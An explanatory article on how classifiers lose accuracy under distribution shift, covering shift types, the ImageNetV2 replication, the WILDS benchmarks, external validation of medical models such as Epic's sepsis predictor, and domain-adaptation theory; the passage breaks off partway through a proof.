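# How reliably classifiers generalise to new inputs under distribution shift

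## What is distribution shift, and what does a test score promise?

A classifier is a learned function that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "tumour" or "healthy" for a tissue slide, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. A learning algorithm takes examples whose correct class (the label) is known and adjusts the function until its outputs mostly match those labels. The developers then measure accuracy, the share of inputs it classifies correctly, on examples from the same source that they kept out of training.

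Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of inputs and labels in training and the distribution in use. Suppose developers train a tumour classifier on slides from three hospitals, and a fourth hospital installs it. The fourth hospital has its own scanner and patients, so the accuracy measured at the other three may not carry over.

### What a test score certifies

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The developer picks a loss function, which penalises each prediction according to how wrong it is, and the algorithm looks for the model with the lowest average penalty over the training examples, known as the empirical risk. But people care about the population risk, which is the average penalty over everything the source could produce. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, explains that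 developers minimise the empirical risk in the hope of lowering the population risk too.

Low error on the training data does not guarantee low error on new inputs. A program that memorised every training image and its label would score 100% on those images but have no basis for labelling a new one. This is why classifiers are scored on a separate test set. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions under which a test score measures the expected error: the test data are independent of the model, they are independent samples from one distribution, and there are enough of them.

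We can calculate fairly exactly how many test examples are enough for a given margin of error. If a fixed classifier has true error rate e, its measured error rate on n fresh examples has a standard deviation of √(e(1−e)/n). This is largest at e = 0.5, where it is half a percentage point for n = 10,000. Two standard deviations cover about 95% of samples, so, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Classification* calculates, the 95% interval for a test on 10,000 examples is at most about one percentage point either way. For a classifier that is right 95% of the time, it is about 0.4 points either way. Halving the interval takes four times as many examples. These figures rely on a large-sample approximation. Hoeffding's inequality holds at any sample size, but it requires more examples for the same one-point margin, roughly 15,000 to bound the error in one direction and about 18,400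 to bound it in both.

The interval is valid for a single classifier chosen without looking at the test set. If a team scores 20 classifiers on the same 10,000 examples, it should expect about one of the 20 intervals to miss the true value. If it designs each new classifier after seeing how the last one scored, information about the test set leaks into the design and the calculation no longer strictly applies. Dive into Deep Learning adds that the problem may be less severe in practice than in the theoretical worst cases.

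All this relies on the i.i.d. ("independent and identically distributed") assumption that every example, in training and in testing, is drawn independently from one unchanging distribution. Strictly, the confidence interval requires this only of the test examples. If they come from the place where the classifier will be used, the score holds there, wherever the training data came from. But developers usually make a test set by splitting one collection at random, so the test examples come from the same hospitals, cameras and years as the training examples. The score then estimates in-distribution (ID) accuracy. A larger test set from the same source makes that estimate more precise, but it doesn't measure out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which is accuracy on examples from a different distribution with the same classes.

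### Three ways for a distribution to change

Write P(x, y) for the probability of meeting input x together with label y. This joint distribution splits into two factors in either of two ways:

- P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x): how common each input is, times how likely each label is given that input.
- P(x, y) = P(y) · P(x | y): how common each class is, times what members of that class look like.

The usual kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. In **covariate shift**, P(x) changes while P(y | x) stays the same. For example, a vision model trained on daytime photographs may be used at night, when the pictures are darker but a pedestrian should still be labelled a pedestrian. In **label shift**, P(y) changes while P(x | y) stays the same. During an influenza outbreak, more of a clinic's patients have influenza, but the disease produces the same symptoms as before. In **concept shift**,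 P(y | x) itself changes. Dive into Deep Learning gives the example of soft drink names in the United States, where the right word for the same drink depends on the region.

Each definition assumes that something does not change, and some such assumption is necessary. The textbook shows this with an example in which the inputs stay exactly the same, but every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. The unlabelled pictures look the same as they would if nothing had changed, so no method can do well in both cases. The assumptions of covariate shift and label shift rule out such a reversal. Under severe concept shift, there may be little to do except collect new labels and retrain.

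The three kinds of shift are less separate than their definitions suggest. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, point out that the literature often leaves open what happens to the factors a definition does not mention. In label shift, for instance, P(y | x) usually changes too, because the same ambiguous cough is more likely to be influenza when influenza is common. They also construct a case that is both label shift and covariate shift. If the inputs of two classes never overlap, changing the proportions of the classes changes P(y) and P(x) but not P(x | y) or P(y | x).

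*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) shows that the existing definition of concept shift fails when new inputs lie outside anything the training distribution could produce. Consider a cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs and then used on cartoons. The training distribution gives cartoons probability zero, so it doesn't define P(y | x) for a cartoon, and there is nothing to compare when asking whether P(y | x) has changed. People still call this covariate shift, reasonably, because a cartoon cat is a cat, but that judgement relies on knowledge about cats that no statistic of the training data could supply.

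Real shifts also combine these kinds. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) analyses a type that includes both covariate and label shift, after criticism that neither assumption alone is sufficient for common tasks. Terminology also varies. González and colleagues list "prior probability shift", "target shift", "class-prior change" and "global drift" among the names for label shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) includes the appearance of new classes in "concept shift", which the definition used here excludes.

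### Label shift worked through

A medical test might be right for 90% of people who have a disease (its sensitivity) and 90% of people who do not (its specificity). Evaluators try it on 1,000 people, half of whom are ill. A screening programme then uses it on another 1,000 people, who differ only in P(y), the proportion who are ill, which is now 5%.

| | 50% ill | 5% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, test positive | 450 | 45 |
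| Ill, test negative | 50 | 5 |
| Healthy, test positive | 50 | 95 |
| Healthy, test negative | 450 | 855 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Share of positive results that are right | 90% | 32% |

Accuracy is the same in both columns, but a positive result is now right only about one time in three, down from nine in ten. This is because the 950 healthy people produce 95 false positives, which outnumber the 45 true positives. Negative results have become more reliable, with 855 of 860 (over 99%) now correct.

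Accuracy stays level here only because sensitivity and specificity are equal. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* gives the general formula for accuracy as sensitivity × prevalence + specificity × (1 − prevalence), where prevalence is the share of people who are ill. With 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, accuracy falls from 85% to 80.5% over the same change in prevalence. The share of positive results that are correct falls from 82% to 19%, the figures given in *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care*. Accuracy can fall much further when sensitivity and specificity are far apart. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* cites a cut-off with 98% sensitivity and 16% specificity, whose accuracy would fall from 57% to about 20% by the same formula.

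All these calculations hold sensitivity and specificity fixed, which is the label-shift assumption applied to medical tests. As *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* notes, this requires disease status to be the only variable affecting the test result. If a screening programme also finds earlier and milder cases than a hospital does, P(x | y) has changed too, and sensitivity may well fall along with prevalence.

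The same arithmetic applies to image classifiers. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) documents three consequences of a change in prevalence across 30 medical image classification tasks: the classifier's predicted probabilities no longer match the real frequencies, the threshold for calling a case positive is no longer the best one, and scores from development data misrepresent performance in use. In one of the paper's illustrations, sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90%, but the Matthews correlation coefficient, a summary score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level, falls from 0.70 to 0.56.

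### New domains, new mixtures, altered images

Describing a shift by its factors requires knowing P(x, y), which is unknown, so researchers who build test sets more often describe shifts by where the data come from. Each source, such as a hospital, a camera location or a text corpus, is called a domain. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a benchmark of ten datasets with shifts from real applications. It treats the whole distribution as a weighted mixture of domains, Σ q_d P_d, where P_d is the distribution inside domain d and q_d is the share of examples that come from it.

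The shift can take two forms. In the first, the classifier is tested on a domain that had zero weight in training. In their tumour dataset, for example, the training slides come from some hospitals and the test slides from another. In the second, which they call subpopulation shift, the test domains all appear in training but with different weights. Their example is a classifier of toxic online comments, where comments mentioning some demographic groups are a small minority of the training set.

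The effect of a changed mixture is easier to measure than the effect of a new domain. If a classifier is right on 97% of a majority group and 60% of a minority group, its overall accuracy is about 95% when the minority supplies 5% of examples and 78.5% when it supplies half. Anyone who had scored the groups separately could have worked out the second figure in advance, which is why Koh and colleagues judge such cases by the worst group instead of the average. No similar calculation gives the accuracy at a new hospital. The tumour dataset has 455,954 examples, but they come from only five hospitals, so it is a small sample for learning how hospitals differ. The two kinds of shift are also hard to separate in practice, since a domain may appear in training at a very low frequency.

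A class can also contain subgroups that the labels don't distinguish. González and colleagues describe ecologists who estimate plankton abundance from pictures, with many species grouped into a few broad classes. When one species blooms, its class becomes more common and the typical member of that class looks different. Because of the second change, this isn't plain label shift, though it would be if each species had its own label.

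Shifts also differ in how researchers obtain the shifted inputs. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call a shift natural if the test set contains only unmodified images, and synthetic if someone has altered existing images to test robustness. Their natural shifts include ImageNetV2, a newly collected test set meant to reproduce that of ImageNet (the standard collection of labelled photographs for object recognition). Their synthetic shifts include added noise, motion blur, simulated fog, heavy JPEG compression, and adversarial examples, in which an algorithm computes tiny pixel changes that make the classifier err. Synthetic shifts are easy to produce and precisely defined, but in their tests robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness to natural ones only weakly at most. Natural shifts can also be atypical.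 For example, ImageNet-A consists of real photographs that its makers selected because a particular network had misclassified them.

The data a developer has from the target domain matters as much as how far away the target is. In domain generalisation, the developer trains on labelled data from one or more source domains and has no data from the target, as when a product ships to hospitals its makers have never heard of. In domain adaptation, the developer also has some target data, usually unlabelled, such as a batch of slides that a hospital hands over before installation. (Koh and colleagues use "domain generalization" for the new-domain shift itself.) *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) explains that a developer without target data has to assume that something stays constant across domains, and even has to guess which training settings will work,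 because no validation set resembles the target.

### Features and read-outs

Most modern classifiers have two parts, and it matters a good deal which data a developer uses to train each one. A feature extractor, typically a deep neural network, turns the input into a list of numbers, called the features or representation. A read-out then turns the features into a class. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz write this as f = w ∘ φ, where φ is the extractor and w is the read-out. Others call the read-out the "head".

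Read-outs are usually simple. Logistic regression multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A support vector machine finds the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the classes. Either can use features that somebody else computed for another purpose.

Developers commonly adapt an extractor that has already been trained on a very large dataset (pretraining) to a new task in one of two ways, linear probing or fine-tuning. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) defines both. A linear probe freezes the extractor and fits only a linear read-out on the labelled examples. With 2,048 features and two classes, that means learning 2,049 numbers. Fine-tuning starts from the same pretrained extractor but adjusts all of its parameters, often many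 millions, together with the read-out. Both are normally forms of ERM, since both minimise average loss on the training examples.

A shift in the inputs affects the read-out only through the features. If the extractor gives a street the same features at night as by day, the read-out's inputs have not shifted. But if the extractor discards a detail that separates two classes, members of both end up with the same features. The right label for those features then depends on which class is more common, so a pure covariate shift in the images can become a concept shift for the read-out.

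Pretraining also makes it less clear which inputs count as new. In the setting that Kumar and colleagues analyse, the pretraining data may already include unlabelled or loosely labelled inputs from the target distribution. A linear probe fitted only on photographs can therefore use features from an extractor whose pretraining data included thousands of cartoons. Cartoons are then out-of-distribution for the probe but not for the extractor.

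## How much accuracy do classifiers lose on new data?

A second test set, made from the same source by the same procedure as the first, is about the smallest shift that researchers can arrange. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built such sets for ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 classes, and CIFAR-10, which has tiny colour pictures in ten classes. Researchers had competed on both benchmarks for almost ten years, testing many models on the same images, so the published accuracies could well have been too high.

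### Rebuilding the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets

For CIFAR-10, the team drew new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection behind the original, and kept the same mix of keywords within each class. Two team members did the labelling, which paid students had done for the original. For ImageNet, the team returned to the photo-hosting site Flickr and considered only photographs uploaded at around the same time as the old ones. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, looked at grids of 48 images and picked out those that showed a given class. At least ten workers judged each image, and the share who picked it is its selection frequency. The grids also included some of the original test images, so the team could choose new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the old ones class by class. The new test sets contain 2,000 images for CIFAR-10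 (CIFAR-10.1) and 10,000 for ImageNet (ImageNetV2).

Write S for the old test set, S′ for the new one, D and D′ for the distributions behind them, and L for a model's error rate. The difference between the two measured error rates then splits into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

- L_S − L_D is the adaptivity gap, the effect of tuning models to the particular images in S.
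- L_D − L_D′ is the distribution gap, which comes from any systematic difference between the two collections.
- L_D′ − L_S′ is the generalisation gap, which here is just the luck of the draw in sampling S′.

Only the last of these has a known size. For 10,000 images, it is at most the one-point margin calculated earlier, and even a 99.99% confidence interval extends at most two points either way.

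Every model lost more accuracy on new data than chance could explain. The drop was 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while an older random-features method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. On ImageNet, the best model, from 2018, fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep learning boom, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. Recht and colleagues estimate that the ImageNet loss equals about five years of progress in the field.

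The best ImageNet model lost more accuracy than the best CIFAR-10 model, but its error rate grew by a smaller factor. The ImageNet model lost almost eleven percentage points, and its error rate rose by a factor of about 1.6. The CIFAR-10 model lost under three points, but its error rate nearly tripled, from 1.6% to 4.5%.

The order of the models hardly changed. The top ImageNet model slipped to third, the fourth rose to first, and AlexNet stayed 64th. This stability is the main evidence against overfitting to the test set. Later models also tended to lose slightly less accuracy than earlier ones, since each point gained on an old test set came with more than a point on the new one. Later models had been through more rounds of tuning on the same images, so they should have lost the most if tuning had produced their higher scores.

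Recht and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not rule out one possibility, that any amount of tuning inflates every model's score by about the same amount, which would preserve the ranking and produce no trend. Ruling this out would probably take new test images from the original distribution, such as a random part of the original collection that its makers had kept hidden for years. The team knew of no such set for either benchmark. They also retuned the models' settings and trained on part of the new data, but neither step explained a loss of this size, so the distribution gap remained their leading explanation.

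### Were the new images harder?

The team had evidence that small choices in how images are selected can change accuracy a lot. They built two more ImageNet test sets from the same Flickr pool. The first contained the ten images per class that the largest share of workers had picked, and models scored on average 2.1 points above their original accuracy. The second contained images that at least 70% of workers had picked, and models scored on average 3.2 points below it. On the matched set, the average loss was 11.8 points. All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs, yet the 14-point spread between them is wider than the spread among all the convolutional networks newer than AlexNet that the team tested.

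So an error in the matching step could produce a large loss by itself. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found such an error. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how recognisable an image is, and the paper uses coins to explain why this matters. Suppose pile A contains rigged coins that always land heads, and pile B contains fair ones. Someone flips every coin ten times and keeps the coins from B that landed heads every time (about one in a thousand). These coins have the same results as those in pile A, but they are still fair. Similarly, the raw Flickr pool holds many unclear pictures, so if a Flickr image and an ImageNet image both get eight votes out of ten, the Flickr image is more likely to be a mediocre one that scored well by chance.

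A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let true selection frequencies follow a Beta(α + 1, β) distribution in ImageNet and a Beta(α, β) distribution, which sits lower, in the Flickr pool. If n workers judge each image, the "matched" set turns out to be a mixture:

n/(n + α + β) · ImageNet + (α + β)/(n + α + β) · Flickr

With α = β = 2 and ten workers, 71% of the mixture follows the intended distribution, and the other 29% looks as though nobody had filtered it. Forty workers would reduce that 29% to 9%, but no finite number of workers would eliminate it.

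Engstrom and colleagues then asked 40 workers to judge each image again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas in the original data the new images had scored two points higher. Reweighting ImageNetV2 using the new frequencies cut the average accuracy loss from 11.7 points to 5.7. Forty judgements per image still leave some of the same bias, and correcting for it reduced the loss to 4.6 points with one method and 3.6 (±1.5) with another. By the last estimate, image selection accounts for about eight of the 11.7 points.

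This correction leaves the classifiers' accuracy on the 10,000 photographs unchanged, but it attributes most of the loss to photographs that crowd workers also found less clear. Recht and colleagues had also blamed slightly "harder" images, but they thought they had matched selection frequency more closely than they had.

Another part of the loss may come from scoring models against a single label. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but a picture of a desk often also shows a screen, a keyboard and a mug, which are all ImageNet classes. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found that about 48% of ImageNetV2 images have more than one valid label, and that models score consistently higher on images with only one. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of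 the ImageNetV2 drop to images with multiple valid labels being more common there than in the original ImageNet.

Scoring can't explain the whole drop, though. In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) had experts review every prediction that 72 models made on about 40,000 images from ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and counted a prediction as correct if it was a valid label for anything in the image. Under this more generous rule, the models' accuracy was still 5 to 8 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2 than on ImageNet.

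The same team also tested people. Five team members studied ImageNet's classes, using a 400-page guide to the fine distinctions, then labelled 1,000 images from each test set in shuffled order.

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (a standard network) | 84.2% | 75.7% | 8.4 |
| FixRes (trained on a billion Instagram images) | 95.5% | 89.6% | 5.9 |
| Lowest-scoring person | 91.9% | 91.1% | 0.8 |
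| Highest-scoring person | 97.3% | 96.5% | 0.8 |

None of the five human labellers lost as much as a percentage point of accuracy on the new set, and one scored half a point higher. With only 1,000 images per set, noise could mask a true loss of one or two points, but not a loss of five or more. Three of the labellers had seen the images months earlier while reviewing the models' predictions, but the losses were just as small for the two who had not.

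This seems to conflict slightly with the finding that crowd workers picked the new images less often, probably because the two groups were doing different tasks. A worker skimming a grid of 48 pictures may miss an unusual view of a throne that a trained labeller, looking at one image with a guide, gets right. If so, the new images are harder in a way that careful people can overcome but the models of 2020 could not.

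### Larger shifts in ordinary photographs

ObjectNet, a test set from 2019, deliberately varies things that photographers normally leave alone, whereas ImageNetV2 tried to change nothing. Paid workers photographed household objects at home, following instructions about the background, the object's rotation and the camera angle, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. The set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet. Classifiers of the time scored some 40 to 45 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet, roughly four times the ImageNetV2 loss.

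These scores are now out of date. Meta's Perception Encoder, released in 2025 and trained on billions of captioned images, scores about 85% on ImageNet, 80% on ImageNetV2 and 88% on ObjectNet. The ObjectNet score covers only the classes that overlap with ImageNet, which makes the task easier than choosing among 1,000, so it isn't directly comparable with the ImageNet score. Still, the model doesn't show the large drop on ObjectNet reported in 2019, though its accuracy falls by about five points on ImageNetV2. Because the training collection is so large, it is also hard to say how new either test set is to the model.

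### Losses in real applications

On seven of the ten WILDS datasets, Koh and colleagues measured the following scores, all with standard networks of about 2020 and ordinary training (ERM):

| Task | What changes | Measure | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | Another hospital | Accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Animals in camera-trap photos | Other cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
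| Genetic changes in cell images | Other laboratory batches | Accuracy | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| Land use in satellite images | Later years | Accuracy, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 |
| Completing program code | Other code repositories | Accuracy on method and class names | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Toxicity of online comments | Mix of demographic groups | Accuracy, worst group (ID: average) | 92.2 | 56.0 |
| Star ratings of product reviews | Other reviewers | Accuracy, 10th-percentile reviewer (ID: average) | 71.9 | 53.8 |

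(Macro F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score per class and then averages over the classes, so a rare species counts as much as a common one.)

The rows are not all comparable. For comments and reviews, the ID column gives the average score over everyone, while the OOD column gives the score for people the classifier serves badly. Part of that gap would exist without any shift, because in any population the classifier scores below its average on the reviewer at the tenth percentile.

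In the other rows, as with ImageNetV2, the new inputs may simply be harder. Koh and colleagues give the example of a detector that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. It will do worse in regions that plant wheat more densely, even if it was trained on photographs from those regions. They argue that a fair comparison keeps the test data fixed and changes only the training data. Where they had enough labelled examples, they trained a second model on a mixture of old and new domains and tested it on the new ones. The ID figures for cell images and satellite images come from such models. Accuracy on the cell images was 39.8% when the training set included their domain and 29.9% when it did not. For satellite images, the figures were 48.6% and 32.3%. Difficulty cannot explain these differences because the test inputs were the same.

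The ID score for the tumour slides comes from the training hospitals, so some of the 23-point loss could reflect harder slides at the new hospital. Accuracy at the new hospital also varied across repeated training runs of the same network, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points, so a developer who trained once could have reported a noticeably better or worse result.

Koh and colleagues admitted a dataset to the benchmark only if its shift caused a large drop in performance, so these results can't be used to estimate the loss from a typical real shift. They left out realistic shifts that barely reduced performance, such as shifts across locations in object recognition for self-driving cars and across users in sentiment classification of Yelp reviews.

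### Medical classifiers at other hospitals

In medicine, external validation means testing a finished model on data from a source that played no part in building it. Researchers usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. Pure label shift, where only the prevalence of the illness changes, does not affect the AUROC.

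One of the best-documented cases is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released it in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside validations covering more than 900,000 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. Across nine hospitals that used the same model, the AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. In one validation at the University of Michigan, the alert caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

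Performance loss varies even among one company's models. Patel and colleagues found that the score for Epic's patient deterioration index fell from 0.80 in the company's own figures to 0.79 in outside evaluations. The score for its unplanned readmission model fell from 0.73 to 0.70, and the score for its end-of-life care model fell from 0.89 to 0.76.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) name two likely causes of the sepsis gap besides distribution shift. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, which is a form of data leakage because a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects infection. Its developers had also measured it against a non-clinical definition of sepsis. The score also depends on whether it is calculated per patient or per prediction. Reported external AUROCs for this model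 range from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

Epic released a second version in 2022 that performs much better. Wong and colleagues followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems and measured AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model at the same sites. Epic's own figures for the new version were 0.83 to 0.86, so the outside results were about as good as the developer's. But all four systems had first fine-tuned the model on their own past patients, so the study tested it on later patients at the same hospitals and gives little evidence of how it would perform at a hospital that hadn't fine-tuned it.

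Even with local tuning, the alert threshold needed to detect 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, so a single threshold would have given very different results across the four sites. At the thresholds that detected 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. As of August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version.

Meta-analyses of image-based diagnosis mostly find smaller losses. Yesil (2026), in *AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often*, summarises one from the Journal of Medical Internet Research that pools 39 studies with 11,558 patients. Its models use MRI scans to tell glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, from metastases, which spread there from elsewhere. Two other meta-analyses cover hidden lymph node spread in early lung cancer (*Diagnostic accuracy of CT-based radiomics for predicting occult lymph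 node metastasis*) and a mutation in certain brain tumours (*Machine learning in neuroimaging for predicting H3K27M mutations in diffuse midline gliomas*).

| Task | Sensitivity, internal → external | Specificity, internal → external |
|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma or metastasis | 88.9% → 83.8% | 83.0% → 80.7% |
| Hidden lymph node spread | 85% → 72% | 78% → 75% |
| H3K27M mutation | 86% → 83% | 82% → 80% |

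Sensitivity falls more than specificity in all three, though for the mutation the differences could easily be due to chance. The 13-point loss of sensitivity for lymph node spread is serious, because the models miss 28% of cases instead of 15%. The table also compares pools of studies, and the internal and external pools may not contain the same models. If teams with more robust models are more willing to test them on external data, the true loss for an average model is larger than the table shows.

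A single study can easily overstate or understate the loss. Yesil's *Childhood Pneumonia AI Fails External Validation Test* (2026) describes a paper in Scientific Reports on predicting liver injury in children with a particular type of pneumonia. The AUROC was 0.914 on the training data, 0.829 on the internal test set and 0.755 among 640 children at a second hospital. The first drop is between training data and held-out data from the same source, so it has nothing to do with the second hospital. The second drop may be mostly noise. Only 4.2% of all the children had liver injury, so if the second hospital had its proportional share, the external figure depends on about 27 cases. By a standard approximation, that gives a margin of roughly 0.1 either side of 0.755, a range that includes the internal test score.

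Many medical models have no reported accuracy on external data. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* reviewed 75 studies of sepsis patients. Of these, 27 included external validation and three included prospective evidence, from patients followed as they came in.

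## What can theory guarantee about a new distribution?

Measured losses range from almost nothing to more than 20 percentage points, so a developer would like some guarantee before using a classifier somewhere new. Any guarantee requires an assumption that links the new distribution (the target) to the training distribution (the source), as the example of swapping all the cat and dog labels suggested. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that no number of labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples removes the need for such an assumption.

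A version of their construction uses whole numbers as inputs. The source produces the odd numbers from 1 to 199, equally often, and their label is always 0. The target produces the even numbers from 0 to 198. In one possible world every even number has label 1, and in another every even number has label 0. The developer sees the same data in both worlds, so a learning algorithm returns the same classifier in both. It classifies each even number correctly in one world and incorrectly in the other. Its target error rates in the two worlds therefore add up to 100%, so at least one of them is 50% or more, which is no better than random guessing.

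By the theorem, for any learning algorithm and random samples of any size, there is a labelling of the target for which the error is at least 50% with probability at least one half.

The covariate shift assumption doesn't help here. It requires P(y | x) to stay the same for each input x, but no number occurs in both distributions, so both worlds satisfy it. Real inputs often don't repeat across distributions either. No two hospitals produce slides that match pixel for pixel, so the assumption rarely links the label of a new input to that of one the classifier has already seen. Most people would guess that the even numbers have label 0 like their neighbours, which requires the further assumption that nearby inputs tend to share a label.

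### Importance weighting

Covariate shift becomes much more useful when the source can produce everything that the target produces. Write P_S and P_T for the source and target distributions, and ℓ(x, y) for the classifier's penalty on an example. Then:

target risk = Σ P_T(x) · P(y | x) · ℓ(x, y)

= Σ P_S(x) · P(y | x) · [P_T(x) / P_S(x)] · ℓ(x, y)

The first line uses the covariate shift assumption that P(y | x) is the same in the source and the target. The second line multiplies and divides by P_S(x). The result is an average over the source in which each example is weighted by w(x) = P_T(x) / P_S(x). A developer who knows these weights can estimate the target risk, and train to minimise it, using only source labels. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, derived weights for fitting statistical models from this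 identity. In practice the developer has to estimate the weights from unlabelled inputs, which gets harder as the two distributions move apart.

Large weights make the estimate noisy. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled photographs and the classifier will work in a place where 90% of photographs are taken at night:

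| Night photographs in training | Weight of each night photograph | Weight of each day photograph | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 610 |
| 100 | 9 | 0.11 | 123 |
| 10 | 90 | 0.10 | 12 |
| 0 | undefined | 0.10 | no valid estimate |

Suppose 90% of the target photographs were taken at night, and accuracy on the target is estimated by reweighting 1,000 labelled photographs. If 100 of the 1,000 were taken at night, the 95% margin on the estimate can be as wide as nine percentage points either way, compared with about three for 1,000 equally weighted examples. If only ten were, the estimate depends almost entirely on those ten. If none were, calculating the weight for a night photograph would require dividing by zero, and the labels contain no information about 90% of the target.

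Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, state formally that the source density must be at least some ε > 0 for every input that can occur in the target distribution. If the largest such ε is small, the weighted estimate has high variance. If no such ε exists, weighting doesn't apply without modification. They add that missing coverage is typical of the high-dimensional problems of modern machine learning. The classifier trained on photographs and used on cartoons is one example.

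In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, Ben-David and Urner (2012) found that even under very strong assumptions about how source and target are related, the total number of examples needed to adapt a classifier grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. They also found settings in which most of these can be unlabelled target examples, which are usually much cheaper to collect.

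Weighting also isn't always necessary. Shimodaira showed that if the model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true P(y | x), unweighted fitting is best in large samples. Tian (2024) explains why in *Lecture 3*. The true parameters minimise the expected loss at every input, so they also minimise the average over any distribution of inputs. Weights matter when the model is too simple. For example, the best straight line through a curve depends on which part of the curve the data come from, and weighting moves the line towards the part where the target inputs lie. For moderate sample sizes, Shimodaira's method chooses weights between the full ratio and no weighting.

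If covariate shift doesn't hold, weighting can do serious harm. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues show this with a learner that can choose only a cut-off, predicting 1 below it and 0 above it. In their example, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with label 1 up to 0.7, label 0 from 0.7 to 0.9, and label 1 again above 0.9. All target inputs are above 0.9. The best cut-off for the source is 0.7, which is wrong on 10% of source inputs and, if the target labels are also 1, on every target input. Weighting ignores everything below 0.9 and moves the cut-off to 1, which removes the target error. But the developer would have the same data if the target labels were 0, and then ordinary training would have no target error and weighting would have 100%.

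### A bound from source error and divergence

A different approach drops the requirement that the source cover the target, and looks for an upper limit on the target error instead of an estimate of it. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let H be the set of classifiers that the learner can choose from, such as all linear read-outs on some fixed features. For two-class problems, every classifier h in H satisfies

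ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the error rates of h on the source and the target.
- ½ d(S, T) is half the divergence between the domains. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs, and ½ d is the largest difference between those two shares over all pairs in H.
- λ is the error of the best joint classifier: the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that a single member of H can achieve.

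The proof compares h with the best joint classifier, h\*. On the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree, so ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h\*) plus their disagreement on the target. That disagreement exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most ½ d. On the source, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, with λ = ε_S(h\*) + ε_T(h\*).

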